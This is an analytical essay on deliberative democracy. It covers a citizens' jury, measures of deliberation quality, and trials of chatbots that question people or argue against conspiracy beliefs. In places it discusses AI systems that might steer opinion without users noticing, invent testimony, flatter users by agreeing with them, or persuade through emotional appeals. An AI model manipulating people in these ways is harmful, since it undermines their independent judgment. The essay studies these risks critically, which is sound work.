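The bus trip is Niemeyer and Blamey's best illustration. The bus was late and had to turn round on the steepest part of the track, ten kilometres short of the communities it was meant to reach. The jurors got out and stood on the road in the middle of the forest. One, given the pseudonym Koda, reported learning little that was new but thinking about "the big picture issues". Another, Keith, had driven the track years before and noticed how much of the forest had grown back. Niemeyer and Blamey concede that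 if the bus had been on time, the jurors would have seen how isolated the residents were and might have given their case more weight. Two community groups had also refused to send witnesses.

A rainforest does not communicate, so reflection that it prompts by itself is not deliberation under the 2010 definition. But the organisers chose the route, and a council engineer and a tour operator gave a commentary along the way. The visit therefore combined communication with seeing the place, and the surveys can't separate their effects.

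The jury's results also do not cleanly separate thinking from talking. The information phase lasted three days and the discussion phase one. The timetable for the first three days included four hours of jury sessions, and jurors could confer for up to twenty minutes before questioning a witness. Anyone who had already changed their mind by Friday evening also had less far to move on Saturday. The results therefore show that most of the change came early, but not that it happened without discussion. Showing that would require a comparison group who heard the same witnesses but never spoke to one another.

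### Goodin's case for deliberation within

Goodin's argument, which does not depend on the jury, starts from a problem of scale. Deliberative theory asks citizens to respond to everyone a decision affects, but no conversation can include millions of people. He points out that even ordinary conversation takes place largely in the listener's head. Speakers leave most of their reasoning unsaid, and listeners fill it in by imagining how things look from the speaker's position. If people can do this for someone in front of them, they can do it for someone who is absent. Goodin (2003) therefore proposes in *Reflective Democracy* that citizens imagine themselves in other people's positions before they vote.

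Goodin's deliberation within would include people who could never attend a meeting, such as those not yet born. Novels, films and news reports can feed the imagination, and a chatbot that questions people before a discussion is meant to prompt the same kind of weighing. Goodin means deliberation within to supplement public talk, not replace it. He has good reason, since an imagined opponent cannot object to being misunderstood.

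### The argumentative theory of reasoning

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have a more basic objection. In 2011 they proposed that human reasoning evolved for arguing, both to find reasons that will convince others and to judge the reasons others offer. If so, people should be biased and lazy when they produce arguments, since a speaker gains little by making the other side's case, and more careful when they evaluate someone else's. A person who reasons alone only produces arguments, so she collects support for what she already thinks and grows more confident. In a group whose members disagree, others challenge her biased arguments. Mercier and the political theorist Hélène Landemore applied this to politics in 2012, arguing that deliberation works when people who disagree exchange arguments and tends to fail when they reason alone or among the like-minded.

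An experiment with a well-known logic puzzle supports them. People see four cards and must decide which to turn over to test a rule about what is on the two sides. In the experiment, which David Moshman and Molly Geil published in 1998, 9 percent of students working alone solved the puzzle, compared with 75 percent of small groups. However, unlike a question about the future of a road, the puzzle has a correct answer that people recognise once someone explains it.

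*Reasons and Inclusion* (2008) reports an experiment closer to politics. Some participants wrote an essay thinking the question through on their own, some simply discussed it, and some followed a process that emphasised giving reasons and including everyone. Those who followed the process reached different decisions from the others, and participants were more likely to change position when their group offered more reasons. This is evidence that deliberating with others adds something private thought does not.

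A defender of Goodin can reply that the jurors were not reasoning alone in Mercier and Sperber's sense, because they were listening to witnesses who contradicted one another. They were therefore mostly evaluating arguments, which the theory says people do well. They also knew that they would soon have to explain themselves to eleven strangers. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded from a review of experiments that people think more even-handedly when they expect to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know.

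Both jurors who had supported bitumen abandoned it, which is also evidence against the claim that people merely defend what they already think. But most of the jurors had never examined the issue closely. Involve's *Changing Hats*, a review for people who run public dialogues, finds that opinions shift mostly on questions people have not yet considered, and that people with settled views tend to fit the evidence to them. Keith, who knew the track, ended with nearly the same ranking he started with.

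The two positions are closer than they look. Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts that reflection goes wrong when people meet no opposition, and Goodin wants people to imagine that opposition. They disagree about whether people can imagine an opponent strong enough to challenge their views. Many probably can't without help, so the quality of the outside prompt matters a great deal.

### Why a change of opinion is not enough

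Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions* notes that a changed opinion may owe more to social pressure than to reflection. Green, Kingzette and Neblo report in their review, *Deliberative Democracy and Political Decision-Making*, that groups of like-minded people often become more extreme after talking. But they also cite evidence that in Deliberative Polls, the participants who learned the most were the most likely to change their preferences. This suggests that information caused some of the change, though people who pay more attention may both learn faster and change their minds more readily.

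James Fishkin argues that a "top of the head" opinion has more authority if it survives being tested against the alternatives, but a survey that records only the opinion will show no effect from the testing.

An average also doesn't show whether people's opinions all shifted together. If a stirring speech had moved every juror one step towards closure, the average would have changed, but the jurors would have stayed in the same order, from most to least in favour of closure. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) measures changes in that order, which it calls opinion mixing, by correlating how people rank on a question before and after deliberating. It covers two large online Deliberative Polls, with samples of 6,342 and 1,529 people in a total of 32 countries. The order changed more among those who deliberated than among those who only took the surveys, on 97 percent of the questions in one poll and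 93 percent in the other, so the participants' opinions did not all shift together. But the order would also change if people were confused or followed different friends, so opinion mixing doesn't prove that anyone reflected.

### Scoring what people say

One alternative is to study the talk itself. Marco Steenbergen, André Bächtiger and two colleagues published the Discourse Quality Index (DQI) in 2003, for use on parliamentary debates. Coders read each speech that demands something and score it on these dimensions:

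- Participation: whether the speaker could speak without interruption.
- Level of justification: whether the speaker gives no reason, an incomplete one, or one or more reasons clearly linked to the demand.
- Content of justification: whether the reasons appeal to the interests of one group or to the common good, including the good of the worst off.
- Respect: how the speaker treats the groups a policy would help, other people's demands, and counterarguments.
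- Constructive politics: whether the speaker holds to a fixed position or offers an alternative or a compromise.

"Keep the cars" would score near zero. A shopkeeper who said "Let the vans in until ten, because we all need deliveries, and then close the street so that children can walk safely" would score well on justification, common good and constructiveness.

The DQI is useful for judging whether a debate was civil and reasoned, but it shows little about reflection, because coders score speakers and the definition of deliberation concerns listeners. A juror who silently reconsidered everything would earn no score. A barrister who never listened could score well, and so could a fluent machine, whether or not anyone took in what it wrote. In a Europe-wide Deliberative Poll, the least privileged participants scored lowest on this sort of measure, as one would expect from Lynn Sanders's criticism.

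### Comparing reasons with choices

The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) is based on the premise that if a group has thought an issue through together, any two members should agree on what to do about as much as they agree on the considerations. In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) have each person sort 20 to 40 statements about the issue by how far they agree with them and rank a handful of options, then calculate the index from the two lists.

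Suppose the shopkeeper, a neighbour and a courier are discussing the plan to close the shopping street. They rate only five considerations, which keeps the arithmetic short. Talking changes how they rank the options but not how they rate the considerations.

| | Shopkeeper | Neighbour | Courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Considerations (5 = agrees most)** | | | |
| Children should be able to walk here safely | 5 | 5 | 2 |
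| Shops need morning deliveries | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Most customers come on foot | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| A closure would push traffic elsewhere | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Drivers should be free to use every street | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Options (1 = first choice), before → after** | | | |
| Close the street all day | 4 → 4 | 2 → 3 | 4 → 4 |
| Close it from ten o'clock | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 2 → 2 |
| Make it one-way | 2 → 2 | 1 → 2 | 3 → 3 |
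| Leave it as it is | 1 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 1 → 1 |

The next step is to correlate each pair's ratings of the considerations, which gives *r*, and their rankings of the options, which gives *q*. Both run from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. For lists without ties, the correlation is 1 − 6S/(n³ − n), where n is the length of the list and S is the sum of the squared differences. The shopkeeper's and the neighbour's ratings differ by 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0, so S is 6 and *r* is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7, which means they largely agree about the street. Their first rankings differ by 2, 0, 1 and 3, so S is 14 and *q* is 1 − 84/60, or −0.4, which means they want different things done with it.

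On a graph with *r* on one axis and *q* on the other, each pair is a point, and perfectly consistent pairs lie on the diagonal line *r* = *q*. The shortest distance from a point to that line is |*r* − *q*|/√2.

| Pair | *r* | *q* before | Distance before | *q* after | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper and neighbour | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.78 | 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Shopkeeper and courier | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.4 | 0.14 |
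| Neighbour and courier | −0.5 | −0.8 | 0.21 | −0.2 | 0.21 |
| Average | | | 0.47 | | 0.14 |

The last step is to scale the average distance, *d*, so that perfect consistency scores 1 and random answers score near 0. The formula is DRI = 1 − 2√2*d*, or 1 minus twice the average gap between *r* and *q*. The group's score rises from −0.33 to 0.60. The shopkeeper and the neighbour now both prefer a closure from ten o'clock, which fits how much they already had in common. The courier still wants the street left alone, which his different view of the considerations explains. Disagreement that people's reasons can explain therefore raises the score, as agreement does.

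Averaging only the pairs that include the courier gives him a personal score. This score rises from 0.10 to 0.50 because the other two changed their answers, although he changed none of his. The DRI measures how people's views fit together, so a rise in the group's score is some evidence that reflection occurred, but a rise in one person's score is not evidence that this person reflected.

### Nineteen forums

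The Bloomfield jury's DRI rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Before deliberating, the jurors agreed fairly well on the considerations, with an average correlation of 0.45, but hardly at all on the options, at 0.13. Afterwards the averages were 0.52 for considerations and 0.72 for options. Niemeyer and Dryzek blame the initial gap on the political campaigns, which had drawn people's attention to the reef and to access and away from concerns they shared.

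Conformity in the rankings alone would not have produced this result. If all twelve jurors had submitted identical rankings but kept their final views on the considerations, every *q* would have been 1, the average gap would have been 0.48, and the DRI would have been only 0.04. But if pressure had made them agree on the considerations as well, the index would have risen. Niemeyer and colleagues answer that people gave their responses in private, and that pairs who still disagreed on both lists also moved closer to the line. This makes conformity a less likely explanation, though people can absorb a group's opinion and still hold it in private.

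Their study covers nineteen forums in Western countries, seventeen of ordinary citizens and two of stakeholders. The DRI rose in sixteen. Taking part raised it by 0.113 on average, on a scale that in most cases runs from 0 to 1. In a Swedish study called Uppsala Speaks, it rose in both groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only took the surveys. That is the best evidence that deliberation caused the increase, although information alone can also raise the index somewhat, and the researchers found it hard to separate the two effects.

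Group building, meaning early activities that prepare people to work together, helped most. Niemeyer and colleagues grade it on five levels. At the third, organisers tell the group what good deliberation requires. At the fourth, members work out their own rules, and at the fifth they also learn to notice how they reason, through training that includes mindfulness exercises. Each additional level was associated with a gain of about 0.076 in the index. Complex issues kept the index lower in groups with little preparation but not in those with the most. Longer forums did no better than shorter ones, and education, age and gender made little difference.

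These comparisons are mostly between forums on different subjects with different surveys, and organisers did not assign group building at random. Only one of the nineteen forums reached the fifth level, and the researchers had usable surveys from only 387 of the 722 participants. It is therefore plausible that group building is important, but the finding needs more experiments like the one in Uppsala.

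On the most complex issues, forums with direct influence over policy tended to score lower than those with little influence, though the difference was clear only between the extremes. Niemeyer and colleagues suspect that people who sense they have power start to bargain for their preferred option, which Habermas called strategic action. If they are right, this poses a problem for Dennis Thompson's insistence on binding decisions.

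In one forum on climate change, the firmest sceptics behaved strategically while decision-makers were present and left once they saw that they would not prevail. The group's DRI was higher after they left. Because a forum's score can rise when the people who most needed persuading leave, anyone who reports a rise should also report who stayed.

The DRI has other limits. Researchers choose the statements, so a consideration they leave out cannot affect the score. They also choose not to judge whether the participants' beliefs are true. The calculation does not require human respondents, so scores have been calculated for language models. A high score also does not rule out manipulation. If the marine scientist had invented the coral surveys, the Bloomfield jurors could have reasoned from them just as consistently, and the index would have risen by just as much.

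## Chatbots that ask questions: the Delft agent and a 2026 trial

The Bloomfield jurors had witnesses, a bus trip and one another to make them think. Most people deciding what they think about a public question have none of these, and a chatbot that asks questions could partly replace them. Because the person makes the claims, the chatbot should also have fewer opportunities to deceive or pressure her than the Reddit accounts had. Researchers at Delft University of Technology took the 2010 definition as their goal for such a chatbot, and in 2026 a team from Google DeepMind and MIT published a large trial of a similar one.

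### The Delft agent

The Delft chatbot belongs to AI-MAPS, a Dutch research project on AI in public safety. In *Reflection, Deliberation and Conversational Agents*, Michaël Grauwde quotes the short definition and says the aim is to build an agent that helps the parties to a decision deliberate reflectively. According to TU Delft's *Conversational Agent*, an early project page, the agent would present people with a scenario, such as managing crowds at a climate protest, and help them reflect on their values before they deliberated with one another. The page also says the agent would not replace anyone.

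The definition describes what happens in the user, which is unusual for a program's specification. The team therefore needed an account of reflection, and Grauwde takes one from the American philosopher John Dewey, who defined it as "active, persistent and careful consideration" of a belief in light of the grounds for it and the conclusions it leads to. He also thought that people start to reflect when something puzzles them. If he was right, asking someone for her opinion is not enough to make her reflect, and a chatbot has to find or create something that puzzles her.

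Grauwde's other starting point is ELIZA, usually considered the first chatbot, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. ELIZA searched for keywords in what a person typed and fitted them into stock replies. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who mostly reflected clients' statements back to them. Someone who typed that she was worried about the traffic might get a question asking why she was worried about the traffic. The program did not process the meaning of her words, but by the short definition this was deliberation if the question made her reconsider. ELIZA could add almost nothing to what she typed, so it could get her to examine her own view but not to weigh anyone else's. It therefore fell short of Goodin's deliberation within.

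The Delft design goes further. Grauwde, Neerincx and Kudina, in *Conversational Agents for Value Reflection*, a short conference paper from November 2024, divide reflection into three stages: awareness, understanding and perspective-taking. Roughly, a person notices which values are at stake, works out why she holds them and where they conflict, and then considers how things look to someone else. The agent has three techniques for moving her along. Suppose the council wants to install cameras that scan crowds for trouble, and the shopkeeper supports this because she wants the street to be safe. The agent might use the techniques like this:

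- A follow-up question takes up what she has just written: "Safe from what?"
- Agonistic inquiry, a term from the political scientist André Bächtiger, means questioning that disputes a claim and insists on an answer: "The cameras will film everyone, including people who have done nothing. Why should your safety count for more than their privacy?"
- An initiated breakdown disrupts her usual way of seeing the matter, so that she has to stop and think: "The software flags your son, who is standing outside the shop waiting for you. What should the police do?"

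The first question repeats only her own word, the second adds an argument, and the third adds a story. None of them threatens or deceives her, but the more a question adds to what she said, the more its author decides what she will think about.

Grauwde and colleagues planned to compare three groups of about 20 people. One group would answer written questions about a scenario on paper, another would use a rule-based chatbot, and the third would use a language model. As *Hybrid LLM-Embedded Dialogue Agents for Learner Reflection* (2026) explains, a rule-based agent follows a decision tree with scripted replies, whereas a language model can respond to whatever a person writes. The Delft team expected richer and more varied reflection from the language model. With the rule-based chatbot, anyone worried about manipulation can read every question in advance, an advantage the team does not discuss.

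They do not appear to have published any results. They call the design "within-subjects", which would mean that everyone tried all three versions, but they assign each person to only one. With 20 people per group, such an experiment has a good chance of detecting only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, three times the effects in the DeepMind trial. Related work continues at Delft, where Grauwde co-supervised Clatici's bachelor's thesis, *How to design post-reflection dialogue from transcripts using the identified values* (2026).

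### Telling people what they value

A conversation like this may be riskiest when the chatbot stops asking questions and sums up. In TU Delft's *Design Scenario*, an early sketch of the agent, a user named Helen answers some questions and the chatbot tells her: "We have determined that freedom is very important for you." She thanks it and goes to deliberate with the other people in the room. Another project page, *Step 3*, lists the danger that users will feel "boxed in a group".

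An earlier Delft experiment suggests the danger is real. In *Memory with Meaning* (Saveur, Axelsson and colleagues, 2024), a small humanoid robot talked with people about their values on three days. The robot posed moral dilemmas set at school, at home and among friends, and recorded which values people's choices expressed. For 28 participants, it based its later remarks on these records. For the other 26, it made random claims about what they had chosen. At the end, everyone saw two charts, one of their recorded values and one that the researchers had falsified, and said which fitted them better.

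Of the people who heard accurate remarks, 27 out of 28 picked the real chart, compared with only 12 out of 26 of those who heard random ones. The random remarks seem to have left people unable to recognise the true picture of themselves, but did not persuade them of a particular false one, since 12 out of 26 is about what guessing would produce. People also rated the robot that made random remarks about as intelligent and likeable as the accurate one. A person in this position will reflect on values that may not be hers, without having felt pressured by the conversation.

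### AI reflectors

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, propose using language models to question whole populations. In their "AI reflector", a language model first asks each person an open question in private and prompts her to reflect on her answer. A model then summarises everyone's considered answers, including the disagreements that remain. They compare the summary to a compass that helps a public find its way, and they argue against using it to make binding decisions.

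Revel and Pénigaud think reflecting in private has some advantages over meeting. Nobody can dominate through rank or rhetorical skill, and there is no group to conform to. But people also do not have to justify their views to anyone. Revel and Pénigaud anticipate this objection and concede that their first step produces internal deliberation, not mutual persuasion. They claim only that it preserves a minimum of deliberative democracy, because people's contributions are uncoerced, informed and attentive to others. The first step can therefore satisfy the short definition of deliberation, but it does not satisfy the mutual one unless people then talk with one another.

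Revel and Pénigaud would allow the model to offer "experiences, testimonies, arguments, and contradictory facts", which needs more caution than they give it. A model can pass on what a real shelter worker has said if it has a source, but making up a shelter worker would repeat what went wrong on Reddit, even if everyone knows that they are talking to a machine. Revel and Pénigaud do worry about coercion, manipulation and overreliance in general, and they suggest that human facilitators, whose job is to notice imbalances of power in a conversation, should help assess the model's influence.

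### The trial

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested the first step on 1,173 people in the United States. Revel is one of the trial's senior authors. Each participant read a short factual briefing on one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring people to work, study or volunteer to keep Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), and letting local police use live facial recognition in public. They rated their agreement from 1 to 7 and then spent seven minutes in one of three ways:

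- In 128 groups, people talked with a chatbot about their view of the policy.
- In 132 groups, people wrote about their view alone.
- In 131 groups, people watched an unrelated video.

They then answered a survey, discussed the policy by text for ten minutes in groups of three, and answered another survey. All three members of a group had spent the seven minutes in the same way. Where possible, each group contained both a supporter and an opponent of the policy.

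Participants saw the same three questions on the screen whether they used the chatbot or did the writing exercise. They were asked for their view and the main consideration behind it. They were also asked what they knew, what they didn't know and what they were assuming, and how someone with a different view might argue. Any difference between the two conditions therefore came from the conversation rather than the questions.

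Li and colleagues, who published the chatbot's instructions in full, told it not to persuade, praise or criticise people, or try to make their views less extreme. They also barred it from using emotional pressure or inventing counterarguments just to challenge people. It had to reply in two or three sentences, and tell people who asked for facts to look them up themselves. It could raise one competing consideration, but not a series of objections, which might make people defensive. The Delft agent's agonistic inquiry would probably break this rule.

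### The Socratic tradition and the illusion of explanatory depth

Li and colleagues trace the approach to Socrates, who in Plato's writing describes himself as a midwife helping other people give birth to their own ideas. In the twentieth century, the philosopher Leonard Nelson and his followers replaced Socrates' cross-examination with a gentler method, in which a facilitator helps a group examine concrete experiences and leaves the conclusions to them. Li and colleagues also place motivational interviewing, a counselling technique, in this non-directive tradition.

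These precedents show that a questioner can be gentle and still be directive. When Socrates questions an enslaved boy about geometry in the *Meno*, his questions supply most of the geometry. Counsellors developed motivational interviewing to get people to drink less, and although the client voices the reasons for change, the counsellor already has a preferred outcome in mind.

The chatbot's instructions also draw on a finding in psychology. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people gave lower ratings of how well they understood a familiar device, such as a zip or a flush toilet, after they had to explain step by step how it works. They called this overconfidence the "illusion of explanatory depth". In 2013, Philip Fernbach and colleagues found that people who explained how a policy would produce its effects also became less sure that they understood it, and their positions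 became more moderate. Li and colleagues therefore let the chatbot ask questions like "How would this work in practice?"

In the trial, however, only the writing exercise weakened people's illusion that they understood the policy. People who had written alone rated their understanding 0.20 standard deviations lower than people who had watched the video, while people who had talked with the chatbot rated theirs about the same as the video group. This is probably because everyone who did the exercise was asked what they did not know, while the chatbot raised the question only when it seemed useful. In their reflections, 41.7 percent of the writers admitted to a gap, compared with 21.5 percent of those who used the chatbot. In both conditions, people who admitted to a gap rated their understanding lower than those who did not.

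So by one reasonable measure of reflection, the chatbot did worse than a sheet of questions. But admitting ignorance did not make people better participants in the discussion, and those who admitted it gave slightly weaker justifications.

### Better discussions, by the machine's own score

The main outcome was the quality of the group discussion, which Li and colleagues measured with a version of the Discourse Quality Index (DQI) adapted to online chat. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*) higher than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the writing groups. Writing alone made no detectable difference. The 0.31 effect means that about 62 percent of the chatbot groups scored above the typical video group, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. That gap was 0.23 points on a scale that goes up to about 15.

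In one high-scoring message, a participant accepted that live facial recognition has advantages but called it "too wide a dragnet" and suggested warrant-backed searches after an incident instead. The chatbot also seemed to help both weaker and stronger contributors, whereas the writing exercise mostly raised the scores of those already near the top. If that result holds up, it partly answers Lynn Sanders's complaint that deliberation rewards people who are already good at it.

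The benefit was clearest in the 303 groups whose members had started on opposite sides, with effects of 0.38 over the video and 0.30 over writing. Li and colleagues found no difference in the 88 groups without opposing views, but with so few groups, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one in the two-sided groups. Most of the one-sided groups also discussed public broadcasting, so the topic may have affected the result. It is clearer that talking with people who agreed made participants more extreme. In one-sided groups, the average distance from the neutral midpoint grew during the discussion from 2.08 to 2.39, out of a possible 3, and it grew whatever people had done beforehand. In two-sided groups it hardly changed.

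The same language model, Google's Gemma 4, questioned people and judged the quality of their discussion. It encouraged them to state their reasons and consider opposing arguments, then gave points for stated reasons and for respect towards opposing arguments. It may also give higher scores to phrasing like its own. In the last two minutes of each conversation, the chatbot was meant to summarise the person's view to give them a clear takeaway. Some people may then have repeated the chatbot's sentences in the discussion that Gemma scored.

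Li and colleagues checked Gemma's scores in two ways. They had a stronger Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, score every message again, and its totals for the groups correlated with Gemma's at 0.88. They also had people score 108 messages, and these scores correlated with Gemma's at 0.70 for the total but hardly at all for respect towards groups. The checks show that Gemma's scores are not arbitrary, but Li and colleagues do not report the chatbot's effect using Gemini's scores or people's, so it remains unclear whether the advantage would hold with a different judge. A judge can agree well with others overall and still score one condition slightly too high, and the effect here is small enough for that to matter. Having people score the discussions without knowing which groups had used the chatbot would settle whether the advantage is real.

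The surveys are a better guide than the DQI to whether people reflected. After the seven minutes, the chatbot group reported more empathy for people with the opposite view than the writing group did (0.15 standard deviations) and a better understanding of their reasons (0.17). Compared with the video group, the chatbot group was clearly ahead only in understanding. After the discussion, most of these differences had faded, largely because the other groups caught up. Li and colleagues suggest that the chatbot gave people some of the benefit of talking with one another before they had done so.

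The writers' opinions also ended up more extreme than the video group's, by 0.14 standard deviations. Li and colleagues read this as support for Mercier and Sperber's theory that people who reason alone become more convinced of what they already think. The evidence is weak because this was one of eighteen comparisons in the same survey, with no correction for testing so many, and the difference had disappeared by the end of the discussion. The writers were also not reliably more extreme than the people who had used the chatbot, so the trial does not establish that the chatbot protects people from the risks of reasoning alone.

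### Did the chatbot steer people?

Opinions moved more after the chatbot than after the other two activities, but the total movement by the end of the discussion was about the same in all three conditions.

| | Chatbot | Writing | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer during the seven minutes | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Switched between for, neutral and against | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average movement during the seven minutes | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
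| Average movement from start to finish | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

One person in six gave a different answer after watching an irrelevant video, which shows how unsteady survey answers are. Of the 30 percent who shifted after using the chatbot, more than half might have done so anyway, so the chatbot's effect was about 13 percentage points.

Li and colleagues decline to call these shifts good or bad, since they could come from reflection or from steering. But they take the equal totals in the last row as a sign that the chatbot "does not systematically steer or over-influence participants". This does not follow, because the totals measure how far people moved and ignore the direction. The average movement among ten people is one point whether five move up a point and five move down a point, or a biased chatbot pushes all ten down a point.

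Their better evidence is that the direction of change from start to finish did not differ between conditions. On average, people in every condition moved about a third of a point against facial recognition and against the Medicaid requirement, and did not move on broadcasting. A chatbot that strongly favored one side on any of these policies should have produced a difference between conditions.

But by then everyone had also spent ten minutes talking with two other people, who could have undone a push from the chatbot. In the chatbot condition, people moved 0.42 points on average in the first stage and 0.55 in the discussion, a total of 0.97, but they ended only 0.73 points from where they had started, so some of them must have moved one way and then back. The natural test for steering would be which way people had moved on each policy just after the seven minutes, when only the chatbot could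 have influenced them, but Li and colleagues do not report this.

Even that test would miss influence that pushes different people in different directions. One transcript shows how this could happen. A participant who mildly supported the Medicaid requirement argued that people who want help from the government should contribute to society. The chatbot asked how the requirement would work in practice, and the participant admitted to having no idea. Later the participant said that health is the main source of wealth. The chatbot asked how that fitted with the earlier argument, given that people may need to be healthy to work. The participant had to think about this, found the logic "somewhat circular", and later told the group that the policy might be unfair to people with health problems. The participant's rating was still 5 after talking to the chatbot and fell to 4 after the group discussion.

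This looks like reflection, and the participant had brought up health, but the chatbot had phrased an objection as a question. It would presumably have asked an opponent of the requirement to consider the case for it. A chatbot that shows everyone the other side could pull people from both ends towards the middle, and their shifts would cancel out in the average. In the survey, people who had used the chatbot were no less extreme afterwards than people who had watched the video, which is some reassurance. There is also no clear sign that the chatbot pushed people towards the extremes, as it would if it agreed with whatever each person already thought, which language models are known to do.

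During the discussion, the gap between the most distant opinions in a group narrowed by 0.56 points among chatbot users, 0.45 among writers and 0.37 among video watchers. Li and colleagues suggest that the chatbot prepared people to find common ground. But all three members of each chatbot group had just talked with the same model, which may have given them the same considerations to agree on. Testing groups in which only one member had used the chatbot would help to separate the two explanations.

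Most participants rated the chatbot as neutral and felt in control of the conversation. This is some evidence that it did not steer them, but people who had been steered without noticing would say the same, as the Delft robot's confused participants might have. Overall, the trial makes it unlikely that the chatbot pushed participants strongly in the same direction on these three policies. It is much weaker evidence against pushes that were small or that varied from person to person, and Li and colleagues warn that even a carefully neutral chatbot might steer opinion unintentionally.

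The trial comes much closer to deliberation than the Reddit experiment. Participants had agreed to take part, they knew when they were talking with a machine, and a notice told them that everyone in their discussion group was human. The writing condition shows that being asked questions and getting replies helps a discussion more than reading the same questions on a screen, but it doesn't show whether it mattered that the questioner was a machine. A patient person with the same instructions might have done as well or better, but the trial did not test this. The machine's clearest advantage is that it can question thousands of people at once.

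Some of the reflection may have come from web searches rather than the conversation. The chatbot suggested a search to 53 people who had asked it for facts, and 22 of them reported looking something up. Those 22 moved 0.76 points on average, more than people in any condition moved during the discussion. With so few people, this may be chance, but it resembles what happened in the Bloomfield jury, whose members changed their minds mostly while gathering information.

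### Steering how people think

A questioner can influence how people reach their conclusions without changing the conclusions. In *Reflecti-Mate*, Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026) studied 128 people facing a big decision in their own lives, such as whether to marry or change jobs. These decisions are not matters of common concern, so the conversations would not be deliberation under the mutual definition, but the finding applies to public questions too. Everyone first wrote down their thoughts unaided. Half then talked with a basic language model instructed to ask short, neutral questions that would help them bring together "head, heart, and gut". The other half talked with a version of the same model that tracked which kinds of consideration each person had neglected and asked about those.

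People who used the plain model ended up using more language about causes and reasons, whether they had begun by writing mostly about feelings, mostly about experience or not much about either. Those who had started out emotional used much less emotional language than before, but part of that drop is to be expected, since people picked out for an unusually high score tend to score lower the next time. Random assignment allows a fair comparison between the two models, and people who used the plain model wrote more analytically than those who used the other by 0.51 standard deviations.

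This measure counts words, and people asked what their heart wants will naturally write about feelings, so it does not measure which group thought better. The result does show that a model can follow an instruction to be neutral and still favour one way of thinking, here the same one that Iris Marion Young and Sanders accused deliberative theory of favouring. Ten participants complained that they wanted advice and got only questions.

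Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an Initial Reaction Ready for Discussion?*, tested a prototype closer to agonistic inquiry. It answers each message with three characters at once: an Interviewer who asks a question, a Mentor who suggests how to organise the point and an Opponent who challenges it. Six students used the prototype and an ordinary chatbot to prepare an opinion for sharing. They valued the Opponent when it identified a real weakness, and one said that discussion would be pointless without someone to disagree. Another found that three replies at once felt like "being publicly judged", a kind of pressure that a rule against threats would not exclude.

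In the nine sessions for which Hong and colleagues recorded the students' confidence before and after, it rose in seven and stayed the same in two, with an average gain of 16.8 points out of 100. They take this as a sign that the students left with a better articulated position, and it may be. Nine sessions are too few to conclude much. But if the illusion of explanatory depth is as common as psychologists think, a chatbot that gets people to examine their opinions should leave at least some of them less confident.

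## Chatbots that argue about conspiracy beliefs

The questioning chatbot in the trial by Li and colleagues told people who wanted facts to look them up. They distinguish their method from earlier work with chatbots that argue, in which the AI "largely supplies the reasoning and the evidence". The best-known work of that kind concerns conspiracy theories, which explain important events as the secret plots of powerful people. Psychologists had long treated believers in such theories as the standard example of people whom evidence does not persuade.

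### Eight minutes with a believer

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier attempts to correct these beliefs had failed because they were too general. Two people who think the moon landing was faked may rely on different evidence, and a standard rebuttal may not address what either of them finds convincing.

Each participant described a conspiracy theory that she found convincing and the evidence that had convinced her. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, condensed this into one sentence, and she rated her confidence in it from 0 to 100. The model was given her reasons and rating and argued against the theory for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. Afterwards she rated the same sentence again. People in the control group talked with the model about cats and dogs, firefighters or the American medical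 system.

Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second, roughly a fifth of the initial belief. In the first experiment, 27 percent of the people who had argued with the model ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. When the researchers contacted participants again two months later, belief had not detectably recovered. A professional fact-checker judged 127 of 128 sampled claims by the model true and one misleading.

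Those are the figures as first published. In 2026 *Science* issued an expression of concern, which Phelan summarises in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The researchers had not screened participants exactly as the article described, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand published a corrected dataset that September. It reduces the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044, but belief still falls by about 20 percent and the effect still persists. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments. The finding looks secure, though the exact numbers may shift a little.

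### What changed people's minds

A changed opinion is weak evidence of reflection, since people also change their answers out of politeness or deference. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to find what caused the change by altering one feature of the dialogue at a time.

| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
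| Model told to be brief | 13.8 |
| Participants told it was a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Model told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version did clearly worse than the original. Without evidence, the model used analogies, stories and emotional appeals, such as asking people to think of the victims of the September 11 attacks. The groups were too small to detect differences of less than about six points, so announcing the aim may have weakened the effect somewhat without this showing in the results. In a second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's reasons had about four-fifths of the effect of a whole conversation.

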